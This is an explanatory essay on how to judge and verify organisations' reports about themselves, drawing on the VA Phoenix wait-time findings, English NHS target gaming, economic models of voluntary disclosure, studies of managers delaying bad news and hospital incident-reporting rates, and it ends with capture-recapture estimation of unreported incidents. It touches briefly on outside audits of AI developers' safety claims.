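# How far to rely on organisations' reports about themselves, and how to verify them

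## Self-reports and the ways they mislead

A self-report is a statement about an organisation's condition or conduct by the people responsible for it. Company accounts, a hospital's waiting-time figures, a water company's test results and the safety documents that an AI company publishes with a new model are self-reports. Investors, regulators, patients and the public rely on them because they usually have little other evidence. The managers whom these readers are trying to judge also hold the records, control access to the site and the staff, and write the reports.

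Economists call this uneven knowledge information asymmetry. TheoryHub's *Information asymmetry*, drawing on the research literature, defines it as an agent having more or better information about actions or intentions than a principal, which creates room for opportunism. The agent does the work and the principal depends on it. For example, directors are agents of the shareholders, and a hospital's managers are agents of the public that funds it. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't observe what the agent does. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* adds that a contract cannot govern something a court cannot verify. A hospital board can offer its director a bonus for short waits, but if the director's own figures are the only evidence, the director can earn the bonus by reporting short waits, whether or not patients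 wait less.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the exact condition under which a principal can use imperfect information about an agent to improve on a contract that pays by results alone. An outsider can therefore gain from a partial and noisy view of the organisation, provided it contains information about what the managers did.

An organisation's figures about itself can be far from accurate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, and in 2013 it aimed to see patients within 14 days. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) examined a random sample of 226 first primary-care appointments at the department's Phoenix hospital and clinics. According to the official data, these patients had waited 24 days on average, and 43%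 had waited more than 14 days. The inspectors found that the average was 115 days and that about 84% had waited more than 14 days. (At least a quarter of the patients had received some care in the meantime, for instance in the emergency department.) The official waiting times counted towards the Phoenix leaders' appraisals, which affected their awards and pay rises.

The inspectors also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a first appointment but were not on the official electronic waiting list. Their wait had not yet begun under the VA's method of counting. Even the figure of 115 days leaves them out, because the sample of 226 came from completed appointments.

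### Four faults and their remedies

Several different things had gone wrong in Phoenix, and they call for different responses. An invented water company with twelve reservoirs makes it easier to keep them apart:

- The report is false: the company states that staff tested every reservoir weekly, when in fact they skipped a fortnight and filled in the log afterwards.
- The report is selective: the company publishes clean results from eleven reservoirs and leaves out the twelfth.
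- The report is late: managers learn in March that a reservoir is contaminated, and they tell customers in September.
- The managers do not know: they report clean water in good faith, because a sensor failed over the winter and nobody has looked at it since.

Penalties are well suited to deterring false statements, because there is a definite claim and a person who made it. If a manager gains G from a lie and expects to be caught with probability p and fined F, a manager who only weighs the money will stay honest when p × F is greater than G. If one lie in twenty is caught, the penalty has to exceed twenty times the gain. How well penalties work therefore depends heavily on the records that make detection possible, and at Phoenix these were poor. Certain audit controls in the scheduling software were off, which limited the inspectors' ability to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered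 the data.

A selective report can escape every penalty for lying, since each sentence in it may be true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, calls this the "completeness problem" and treats it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits. The remedy is to compare the report with a list of everything that should be in it, preferably one that the report's writers do not control. The Phoenix inspectors did a simple version of this check. They took a list of 1,138 newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment and had waited an average of 200 days, and found only 53 of them on the electronic waiting list. But the check could only detect omissions of veterans who were on the first list. Others had asked for appointments by telephone, and until March 2014 staff destroyed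 the printouts of those calls once they had dealt with them, so the inspectors could not confirm that all of these callers ever got an appointment.

Checking that a report is complete does little to stop it from coming late. The water company's September report may contain everything, but people will have drunk the water all summer. The remedy is a deadline that runs from an event an outsider can date. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recounts from press reports that an outside consulting firm gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, in late March 2013, and that some senior White House officials heard about the warning in April. The site failed badly at its launch on 1 October. Some lawmakers have said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. A rule that such warnings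 must go to Congress within, say, thirty days would have been easy to enforce, because the consultants' warning had a date.

A deadline doesn't help if nobody has discovered the problem, and penalties can discourage people from looking for it. If the law punishes only managers who knowingly misstate the facts, a nervous manager is safest not finding out. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English National Health Service (NHS), Bevan and Hood (2006) note that central government never systematically audited the performance figures hospitals sent in, and that a suspicious observer might conclude it also preferred not to find out.

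When an organisation may not know how well it is performing, its report needs to be checked against a separate measurement. English emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. For 2004/05 the official figure was 96%, but in a survey of patients it was 77%. Some of that gap may come from patients' faulty memory, and the gap alone doesn't show whether hospital staff adjusted the times or recorded them badly. Bevan and Hood note that government auditors had found weak arrangements for recording time, with some computer systems more than ten years old. Whichever explanation is right, a difference of 19 percentage points is reason enough not to take the 96% on trust.

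### Kinds of report and kinds of check

Self-reports come in two main types. A status report describes current conditions, such as performance, the level of risk or the state of safeguards. An incident report describes a particular failure or unintended event. Status reports usually arrive on a schedule, so outsiders notice when one is missing. Because incident reports have no schedule, outsiders can't tell a year in which managers kept an incident quiet from a year without incidents.

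Self-reports can mislead even when nobody lies. Bevan and Hood contrast two English hospitals. St George's in London twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its heart and lung transplant programme in 2000, and suspended the programme on its own initiative. The Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s did not try to hide very high death rates in its children's heart surgery, but it did not volunteer them either. Someone who relied on incident reports would have heard about the failures at St George's and missed those at Bristol.

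People also use the words for outside checks loosely. Verification means checking whether a stated claim is true, such as whether these 226 veterans waited 24 days on average. It is worth little unless the evidence comes from a source the claimant does not control. Evaluation means measuring or analysing how something performs, such as how long new patients in Phoenix wait, and it does not require a claim from management. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that includes verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic examination of claims or practices against stated criteria. It ends in a written conclusion, and how much confidence that conclusion deserves depends on what the auditor could see.

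An organisation's claims are easy to verify if it claims very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that statement and the reader would learn nothing useful, so they want audits to measure AI companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. They also give two reasons for not leaving the job to the developers. Developers are under commercial pressure to release products, and even honest developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build.

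### How an honest manager produces a misleading report

Senior managers see little of their organisation first-hand. They depend on reports from subordinates, who depend on reports from their own subordinates, so the principal-agent problem recurs at every level of the hierarchy. Fulk and Mani's *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships* uses "distortion" to mean the changes people make to messages as they pass them up.

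These changes tend to make the news sound better than it is. CBIA's *So How's the Project Going?*, a business association's summary of research on project reporting that draws on 14 earlier investigations, attributes this mainly to employees having less power than the people they report to, and to a climate in many organisations that discourages bad news. It can happen without anyone lying outright. For example, an engineer writes "serious risk of delay", her supervisor softens it to "some schedule pressure", and the department head, who has to cover twelve projects on one page, marks the project amber.

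Small losses of bad news at each level of an organisation add up. If there are four levels between the shop floor and the chief executive, and each passes on all the good news but only nine warnings out of ten, the chief executive hears about 66% of the warnings (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An annual report that this executive writes sincerely will still be too cheerful, and because the error is in the same direction every year, it won't average out over time.

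The arithmetic treats the levels as independent, which is probably wrong. *When bad news is sugarcoated* presents a theoretical model in which members of an organisation distort the truth most when performance falls below their aspirations, and influence how much their colleagues distort it. If the model is realistic, filtering is heaviest when outsiders most need the facts, and it varies greatly between organisations.

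*Can we talk?* (2021), which surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks, suggests that a good working relationship with the supervisor makes people less reluctant to pass on bad news. This evidence comes from a single employer and relies on what employees said about themselves. Bringing in auditors does not always help. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, observed projects in which the team saw the auditors' scrutiny as unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, and distrust grew on both sides.

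Numerical targets can mislead a manager even where staff report every number they have. From 2001 the English NHS gave its hospital and ambulance organisations, known as trusts, annual star ratings that rested mainly on a few key targets, and the managers of trusts with poor scores risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood point out that when a trust reports a target as met, the people at the centre cannot tell which of four things has happened:

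- All is well.
- Measured work has improved at the expense of work that nobody measures. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a consequence.
- Staff have met the number and defeated its purpose. Emergency patients were supposed to get a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals complied by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.
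- The trust missed the target and someone has manipulated the data. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and in a third of ambulance trusts investigators found evidence of "corrected" response times, with a suspicious pile-up of calls at just under eight minutes.

The targets did achieve something. By March 2003 almost no patient in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned admission, against 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood call the improvements dramatic but say that nobody knows how much of them was genuine. The economist Charles Goodhart had anticipated this difficulty. What is now called Goodhart's law states that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because the people who produce the data change their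 behaviour.

A reader who assumes fraud behind every wrong figure will often be mistaken. When public auditors made spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The true count may be higher than three, because deliberate misreporting is harder to prove than an error, but the auditors found no evidence of intent behind most of the errors.

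Phoenix falls between the two. Many schedulers there appear to have looked up the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient wanted, which produced a recorded wait of zero days. Among established primary-care patients, 66% of appointments showed no wait. Elsewhere in the VA, supervisors received lists of schedulers whose appointments exceeded the 14-day goal, and schedulers at one site changed the dates to stay off the list. A director who saw only the totals might have believed them, and when the VA Office of Inspector General published these interim findings, it had not yet established how far senior managers were involved. National officials had much less excuse for believing the figures. The Inspector General's office had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and in April 2010 a senior VA official had circulated a memorandum describing many of the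 same tricks. Managers who keep publishing the figures after such warnings, without measuring again, are choosing not to find out whether they are accurate.

A reader with a self-report in hand usually can't tell at the outset which of these faults it has. These questions narrow it down:

1. What did the people who wrote it have reason to leave out?
2. Of the events that ought to appear in a report like this, what share usually does?
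3. If things had started to go wrong, how long could that have continued before anyone noticed, and how much longer before outsiders heard?
4. If someone has checked the report, which claims and records did the check cover?
5. Who chose and paid the checker, and has anyone independently measured the same thing again?
6. If the organisation is an AI developer, which of the answers rest on evidence that the company does not control?

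## What managers have reason to leave out

If readers always assumed the worst about anything missing from a report, managers would gain little by leaving things out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each formalised this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. It describes most real reports poorly, but its assumptions are explicit, so when managers leave something out, a reader can look for the assumption that doesn't hold.

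### The unravelling argument

Suppose ten water companies have quality scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each company's managers know its score. They can publish it or say nothing, but they can't get away with a false score, because anyone can check. They all want customers to think as well of their water as possible.

If all ten companies start out silent, customers who know only that the scores run from 1 to 10 will assume the average, 5.5, for every company. Managers with a score of 6 or more will publish to improve on that. Customers now know that a silent company has a score between 1 and 5, so they assume 3, which gives the companies with 4 and 5 a reason to publish. The average among the silent companies drops to 2, so the company with 3 publishes. The average then drops to 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with the lowest score stays silent, and customers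 can work out that its score is 1.

In practice, sceptical customers can skip these rounds and treat any silence as a score of 1 from the start. Managers who expect this will publish straight away.

If the argument held generally, a law against lying would make laws that force organisations to disclose information mostly unnecessary. But it holds only if disclosure costs nothing and readers can check the claims, know that the manager has the information, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

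### When outsiders can't tell whether the manager knows

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that everyone knows the manager is informed. A silent manager may be hiding something or may have nothing to report, and a manager with nothing to report cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

A worked case shows how much they can hide. Let the true value of whatever the manager reports on lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager learns the value with probability p. An informed manager can disclose it truthfully or stay silent, an uninformed manager can only stay silent, and both want outsiders' estimate to be as high as possible. Let t be the value that outsiders assume when they hear nothing. An informed manager discloses anything above t and withholds anything below it, which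 is enough to find t:

1. An uninformed manager is silent. This happens with probability 1 − p, and the average value is then 1/2.
2. An informed manager is silent if the value is below t. This happens with probability p × t, and the average value is then t/2.
3. Outsiders' estimate for a silent organisation is the weighted average of the two cases: t = [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].
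4. Multiplying out gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0.
5. The positive solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. If s stands for √(1 − p), then p = 1 − s², and the solution simplifies to t = s/(1 + s).

By the same algebra, the share of silent managers who are hiding something is 1 − s, and the share of all managers who are hiding something is s × (1 − s).

| Chance that the manager is informed (p) | Managers withhold values below (t) | Share of silent managers who are hiding news | Share of all managers who are hiding news |
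|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% |

A duty to monitor, such as a law that makes water companies test every reservoir weekly, raises p, the probability that a manager is informed. Informed managers can then hide less: the worst 41% of values when p is 0.5, but only the worst 9% when p is 0.99. As p rises, however, the share of all managers who are hiding something goes up before it comes down, because under a half-enforced duty some managers learn bad news they would not otherwise have had, and can still hide it. A regulator who wants less concealment should therefore aim for near-universal monitoring, and shouldn't be surprised if a modest improvement seems to achieve little.

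Outsiders also have to know that the monitoring took place, since managers respond to what outsiders believe about p. If a company tests every reservoir every week, but its customers think there is only an even chance that it tests at all, its managers can still hide the worst 41% of results. A good monitoring duty would therefore require public proof that each test happened, such as a dated laboratory receipt, even if the result stays private. Customers who have seen the receipt know that a result exists, so the unravelling argument applies again.

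In Dye's model, managers never prefer ignorance, because if they know the value they can publish it when it is good and keep quiet when it is bad. They have reason to avoid finding out only if the law punishes them for concealing what they know. A duty to monitor removes that reason, provided that the penalty for not monitoring isn't much lighter than the penalty for concealing.

The thresholds in the table illustrate the mechanism, but real managers appear to withhold less than the formula implies. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, fitted a more elaborate model of this type to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers face obstacles to disclosure 35% of the time, that silent managers have information 24% of the time, and that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time. The simple formula, with p at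 0.65, gives 37% instead of 17%. The paper also found that investors' scepticism about silent companies cuts strategic withholding by a third, so some of the pressure that drives unravelling exists in financial markets.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia (1983) kept the assumption that everyone knows the manager is informed, but added a cost of disclosure. For example, a competitor might learn something from the published figures, good or bad.

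Suppose publishing costs c on the same scale from 0 to 1. If managers withhold everything below t, outsiders value a silent organisation at t/2. A manager whose value is exactly t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and is indifferent between the two, so t = 2c. If publishing costs 5% of the scale, managers withhold the worst 10% of results.

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. Nearly three-fifths agreed that the risk of giving away company secrets was an important barrier to voluntary disclosure. Even more, 69.6%, worried about setting a precedent that would be hard to keep up. For example, a water company that publishes monthly results in a good year will have to keep publishing them in a bad one, or explain why it has stopped.

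Managers can also easily plead secrecy when their real reason for withholding information is that it is bad news. American companies have to file their important contracts publicly, but they can black out sensitive passages. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes that companies also use this freedom to hide unfavourable information. Verrecchia's model suggests a check. If disclosing certain details would really harm a company, it would do so whether the results were good or bad, so a company that publishes those details for its successful tests but pleads secrecy about them for its failed ones probably has another reason. Readers can apply the same check to AI developers' trade-secret arguments.

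### When readers are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also stops if readers are too trusting. Suppose a fraction n of them assume that a silent organisation is average, at 0.5, the rest reason correctly, and the manager cares about the average opinion. The manager then withholds results below a threshold t, where t = n/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n/(1 + n). If a quarter of readers are trusting, managers can withhold the worst fifth of results.

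Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied voluntary disclosure in a laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

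The senders in this game always had the information and could disclose it for free, so neither Dye's explanation nor Verrecchia's can account for the result. A laboratory game can't show how many professional investors make the same mistake. But feedback seems important to me for readers of other kinds of report too. An investor finds out every quarter what a company's silence meant, whereas someone reading a hospital's safety report may never find out. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

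### Evidence that managers hold back bad news

Withholding is hard to measure directly because researchers can't see what managers knew or when they knew it. They have to infer this, mostly from share prices and trading.

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how share prices react to good and bad news. If managers release or leak good news promptly but let bad news build up until it passes some threshold, each announcement of bad news will contain more information and move the price further. The researchers found this pattern and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. According to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, an unsigned review of the study, the announcements were dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and the gap between the two reactions shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, the American rule of 2000 that stopped managers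 from giving news to selected people first. Letting bad news build up can also make an organisation's collapse appear more sudden.

A gap like this could also arise if managers announced bad news only when it was severe, because prices would then fall further on it. Leaks could also produce one. If investors have already heard the good news privately, the price will hardly move on the day it is announced, even if managers never delay bad news. The reviewer reports that Kothari and colleagues tested four competing explanations before settling on delay. I would still want a different kind of evidence before relying on that explanation.

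In *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019), Bao, Kim and colleagues found that companies whose managers appeared to have more private bad news disclosed less of it. They used unusually high short selling as a sign of such news. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall, and earlier research had found that they and managers know many of the same things. To measure disclosure, the researchers counted bad news in earnings guidance and in the reports that American companies file after major events. The pattern was weaker where the risk of a lawsuit was higher, and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. The study's main weakness is that short sellers may deliberately seek out secretive companies, which would produce the same correlation.

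Managers give a more flattering account of themselves. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents said they released good and bad news equally fast, 26.6% said they released bad news faster and 20.5% said they released good news faster. Only about one in ten executives responded, and they were reporting on their own honesty, so these answers are weak evidence about the average company. The differences between respondents are more informative. Sales were shrinking by 0.9% at companies that said they delayed bad news, and growing by 9.4% at companies that said they released it faster. Two-thirds of executives agreed that they delay bad news to allow time for analysis. In interviews, some also admitted to waiting in the hope that things would improve before the next compulsory report, so that they might never have to release the news.

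Managers' fear of losing their jobs may explain much of the delay. Researchers report in the abstract of a talk at SMU School of Accountancy that managers still delayed bad news after the rule of 2000, but not at companies that had promised their chief executive a large enough payment on dismissal. The University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* puts the amount at about $8 million, or nine times a typical chief executive's yearly salary. Companies that promise such payments may differ from others in ways that also affect candour, so this doesn't prove that the payment changes the behaviour. But the finding is consistent with what happened at the Phoenix hospital, where the leaders' appraisals depended on the waiting times they reported.

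### When fear of lawsuits brings bad news out early

Some managers, however, announce bad news before they have to. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, argued that they do so because shareholders may sue a company that withheld it. In a random sample of 93 companies on NASDAQ, an American stock exchange, from 1981 to 1990, Skinner found only about one voluntary earnings disclosure for every ten quarterly announcements. But as Billings and Cedergren (2015) recount in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, 25% of the companies facing large negative earnings news disclosed it in advance, compared with 6% of those facing large positive news.

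Managers were about four times as likely to speak up early about bad news as about good news, so they do not always hide it. Yet three-quarters of the companies with large bad news gave no warning. In more recent data, drawn from 107,307 quarterly earnings announcements in the decade after October 2000, Billings and Cedergren found that 74% of companies with disappointing results ahead stayed silent. Even among companies that had recently been giving guidance, 52% stayed silent.

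Some of these managers presumably didn't know yet. But Billings and Cedergren also found that managers were less likely to warn when they had sold more of their own shares in the two weeks after the previous quarter's results, which ignorance would not explain. Managers were more likely to warn when their company faced a higher risk of litigation, which supports Skinner's theory as an explanation of why some managers warn.

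It is less clear that warning early prevents lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that early disclosures were more common in quarters that ended in litigation. His explanation is that managers are more inclined to warn when the news is worse, and worse news attracts lawsuits anyway. A trade-press column, IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011), reports that, on the contrary, companies that waited until the last weeks of a quarter were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that announced in the first weeks. The researchers couldn't observe when each company received the bad news, so I would not take the number literally. Billings and Cedergren compared companies that shareholders had sued with similar companies they hadn't, and took the managers' share sales into account. They found that silence and selling each raised the risk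 of a lawsuit, and that doing both raised it further.

The test for whether a penalty deters lying also applies to a manager deciding whether to disclose bad news. Disclosing it brings a loss, D. Hiding it avoids that loss unless the news comes out anyway, which happens with probability q. The manager then suffers D plus an additional penalty, L, for having hidden it. Disclosure is therefore the better choice on average when q × (D + L) is greater than D.

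If bad news is certain to come out, any additional penalty for hiding it is enough to make reporting it the better choice for a manager. If the news has a one in five chance of coming out, the additional penalty has to be more than four times the harm the manager would suffer from the news itself.

Few subjects give managers more reason to be candid than quarterly earnings. The company has to publish the figures within weeks, on a known date, and lawyers are watching for sudden drops in the share price. Most managers stay silent even so, which suggests that delay is valuable in itself, since it gives them time to sell shares, collect a bonus or find another job. There may be no date by which the truth about a contaminated reservoir or a falsified waiting list has to come out. I therefore think we shouldn't expect litigation to produce early warnings in such cases merely because it sometimes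 does for earnings.

In *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hrishikesh Desai and Daniel Schaupp report that healthy companies issue more forecasts as their finances weaken, while companies already in distress issue fewer as the distress deepens. They suggest that managers of a failing company don't expect to keep their jobs long enough to face the penalties, and that they worry about suppliers panicking. If so, managers' early candour about small problems is weak evidence that they would be candid about a fatal one.

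Managers may also hold back bad news until the whole economy is doing badly, when they can blame outside events, according to a theoretical model described in Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012).

### Listing a given manager's incentives

It is best to make the list before reading the report, because otherwise the report's headings tend to determine what the reader thinks to look for. The invented water company, whose twelfth reservoir is contaminated, can be the example.

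1. **Name the people who wrote and approved the report, and what each stands to lose.** Look for bonuses, job security and shares they can soon sell. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* raises the concern that stock-based pay works badly when managers can cash it in early. If the operations director's bonus depends on clean test results, the twelfth reservoir goes on the list.
2. **Write down what these people must know.** A legal duty to test, a laboratory invoice or an alarm log all show that a result exists. If it exists and the report doesn't mention it, assume something close to the worst. If nobody can show that the company ever tested the reservoir, silence is weaker evidence of bad news, and the missing test is itself a finding.
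3. **Work out how each piece of bad news would come out if the managers said nothing, and when.** Customers would notice foul-smelling water within a day. They might not notice a slow chemical leak for years, by which time the director may have retired.
4. **Test every stated reason for withholding against good news.** If the company says that reservoir results are a security risk, check whether it published them last year, when they were good.
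5. **Ask what the managers gave up to get a good figure.** In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice some economic value for smoother earnings, and delaying maintenance was one of the methods. The water company's costs may be accurate and low because it has stopped repairing pipes.
6. **Put the items in order.** Start with those that the managers must know about, that would hurt them personally, that they could disclose cheaply, and that nobody else is likely to reveal. Look for these in the report first, and ask for the underlying records if they aren't there.

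## Estimating how much goes unreported

A list of likely omissions shows a reader where to look, but not how much is missing. To estimate that, the reader needs the reporting rate, which is the share of actual events that the organisation reports. If the water company had 50 contamination incidents last year and reported 10, its reporting rate was 20%. Someone other than the company has to work out the total of 50, without relying on the company's reports.

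### Hospitals' incident reports and patients' records

Hospitals are a good place to measure reporting rates because they keep two records of the same events. Staff should file an incident report when they notice that treatment has harmed a patient, and the patient's medical record often shows signs of the harm even if no one files a report.

The inspector general of the US health department used both records in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The comparison had three steps:

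1. Inspectors drew a random sample of 780 patients from the nearly one million people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for over-65s, who left hospital in October 2008.
2. Nurses and coders screened these patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient badly enough to need treatment or worse. An event could count even if nobody had made a mistake.
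3. The inspectors described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events.

The hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. Allowing for the size of the sample, the national rate was probably between 10% and 18%. The hospitals were answering two years after the events and may have lost some reports or preferred not to hand them over, in which case the true rate was higher. On the other hand, some harm never reaches the medical record, so the doctors couldn't have found it.

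Even among the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, staff had reported only 2.

Staff don't seem to have concealed most of the unreported events. According to the hospitals' administrators, staff probably hadn't thought of 62% of all the events as reportable, most often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but didn't report in these cases. These explanations are also self-reports, but they are plausible because none of the 34 hospitals where inspectors interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

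Reporting rates also varied widely around the 14% average, depending on the type of event. Staff reported all five falls with injury in the sample, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. A fall happens at a particular moment and somebody usually finds the patient on the floor, whereas excess fluid builds up over hours and several shifts. Anyone applying a reporting rate from one field to another should therefore check that the events are about equally easy to notice.

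Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found a much lower rate. They examined 795 adult admissions from October 2004 at three large American hospitals, all with well-developed safety programmes. They counted any unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or caused death. Reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as a dose of an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and then checked whether medical care had harmed the patient. The researchers also used a computer to screen the diagnostic codes that hospitals enter when a patient leaves, and looked up staff's voluntary reports.

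| Method | Events found | Share of all 393 events |
|---|---|---|
| Record review with triggers | 354 | 90% |
| Computer screen of diagnostic codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

The figure of 1% may be too low. The three counts add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may also have reported some of the 354. But at one of the hospitals, the researchers checked all three methods against a fuller search of each patient's entire file, and voluntary reports had not identified any harmed patients there.

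The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the trigger method and partly funded the study, and all the researchers had some affiliation with the institute. They therefore had an interest in showing that the method finds more harm than other methods do. HHS OIG had no such interest and also found that most harm went unreported, although its nurses used a modified version of the same method.

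### Whether hospitals have improved

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in 2025 in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. A review of 770 patients' records found 299 harm events, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and that the inspectors couldn't tell whether another 16% were.

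Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 events (35%), and the true rate could be as high as 51%. The earlier rate was 14%, but the inspectors had changed what they counted. In 2012 they asked about incident reporting systems, and in the follow-up they asked about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Hospitals most often flagged the 94 events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals do seem to know about more of the harm they cause, but these figures are poor evidence that staff have become more willing to report it.

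Definitions also remain a problem, since staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Becker's (2025), a trade publication, quotes the inspectors' observation that one hospital may require a report for an event that another doesn't consider reportable. A difference between two hospitals' incident counts may therefore mostly reflect their different definitions.

Outsiders learn about still fewer events, because managers don't pass on everything their systems capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked whether hospitals had reported the 94 captured events externally. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they had reported five. State rules covered eight of the 15, and hospitals had reported one of those. Two of the seven not reported to states had contributed to a patient's death. Some failures came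 from misreading the rules. For example, staff at one hospital didn't report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, although the inspectors' doctors found it had developed more than three days after admission.

Hospitals also reported seven events voluntarily. Outside bodies are therefore known to have received reports of 12 of the 266 events, or about 5%, not counting reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. Anyone using a reporting rate needs to know which stage it applies to, because a hospital's managers might know about a third or more of the harm while the regulator hears about a twentieth.

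### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Few organisations keep anything as thorough as a medical record for outsiders to search. More often, outsiders have a second incomplete list, made up of complaints, court cases, insurance claims or press reports. A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing a first catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

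Suppose a firm reports 20 incidents, outsiders find 12, and 4 incidents are on both lists.

1. The outsiders' 12 incidents serve as a test of the firm. It reported 4 of them, so its reporting rate is about 4/12, or one third.
2. If the firm reported the same share of the incidents that the outsiders missed, its 20 reports are a third of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 60. In general, total = (list A × list B) / overlap, which here is 20 × 12 / 4 = 60.

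The two lists together contain 28 different incidents (20 + 12 − 4), so about 32 are on neither list.

With small numbers this formula tends to overestimate the total, and it gives no answer if the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction deals with both problems by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end: (21 × 13) / 5 − 1 = 53.6, or about 54 incidents. The standard error, from the usual formula for Chapman's estimate, is about 15, so anything from the 28 known incidents to more than 80 is compatible with the data. With only four matches, we can conclude that the firm's 20 reports are probably far from complete, but we can't tell whether there were 45 incidents or 70.

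The method also rests on assumptions that real lists often break:

- **Both lists cover the same kind of event, at the same sites, over the same period.** If the outsiders count near misses and the firm counts only actual harm, many of the outsiders' incidents could never have matched, and the estimate comes out too high.
- **Whoever compares the lists recognises every match.** Vague or anonymous descriptions make this hard. If the firm and the outsiders describe the same leak so differently that nobody connects them, the overlap drops from 4 to 3 and the simple estimate jumps from 60 to 80.
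- **The lists don't favour the same incidents.** Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 20 are obvious and 80 obscure, and each list catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 24 incidents and the overlap is about 14, so the formula gives about 42 instead of 100. Estimating the obvious and obscure incidents separately solves this, provided someone can sort them.
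- **Being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other.** For reports by an organisation about itself, this assumption is probably the least safe.

Managers have least to lose by admitting incidents that everyone already knows about. Suppose there were 60 incidents and outsiders found 12. The firm admits 10 of those 12, since denying them is pointless, but only 10 of the other 48. It has reported 20 incidents, as before, but the overlap is now 10, so the formula gives 20 × 12 / 10 = 24. An analyst would conclude that the firm had reported 83% of its incidents, when it had reported only a third of them, and about a fifth of those that outsiders hadn't found.

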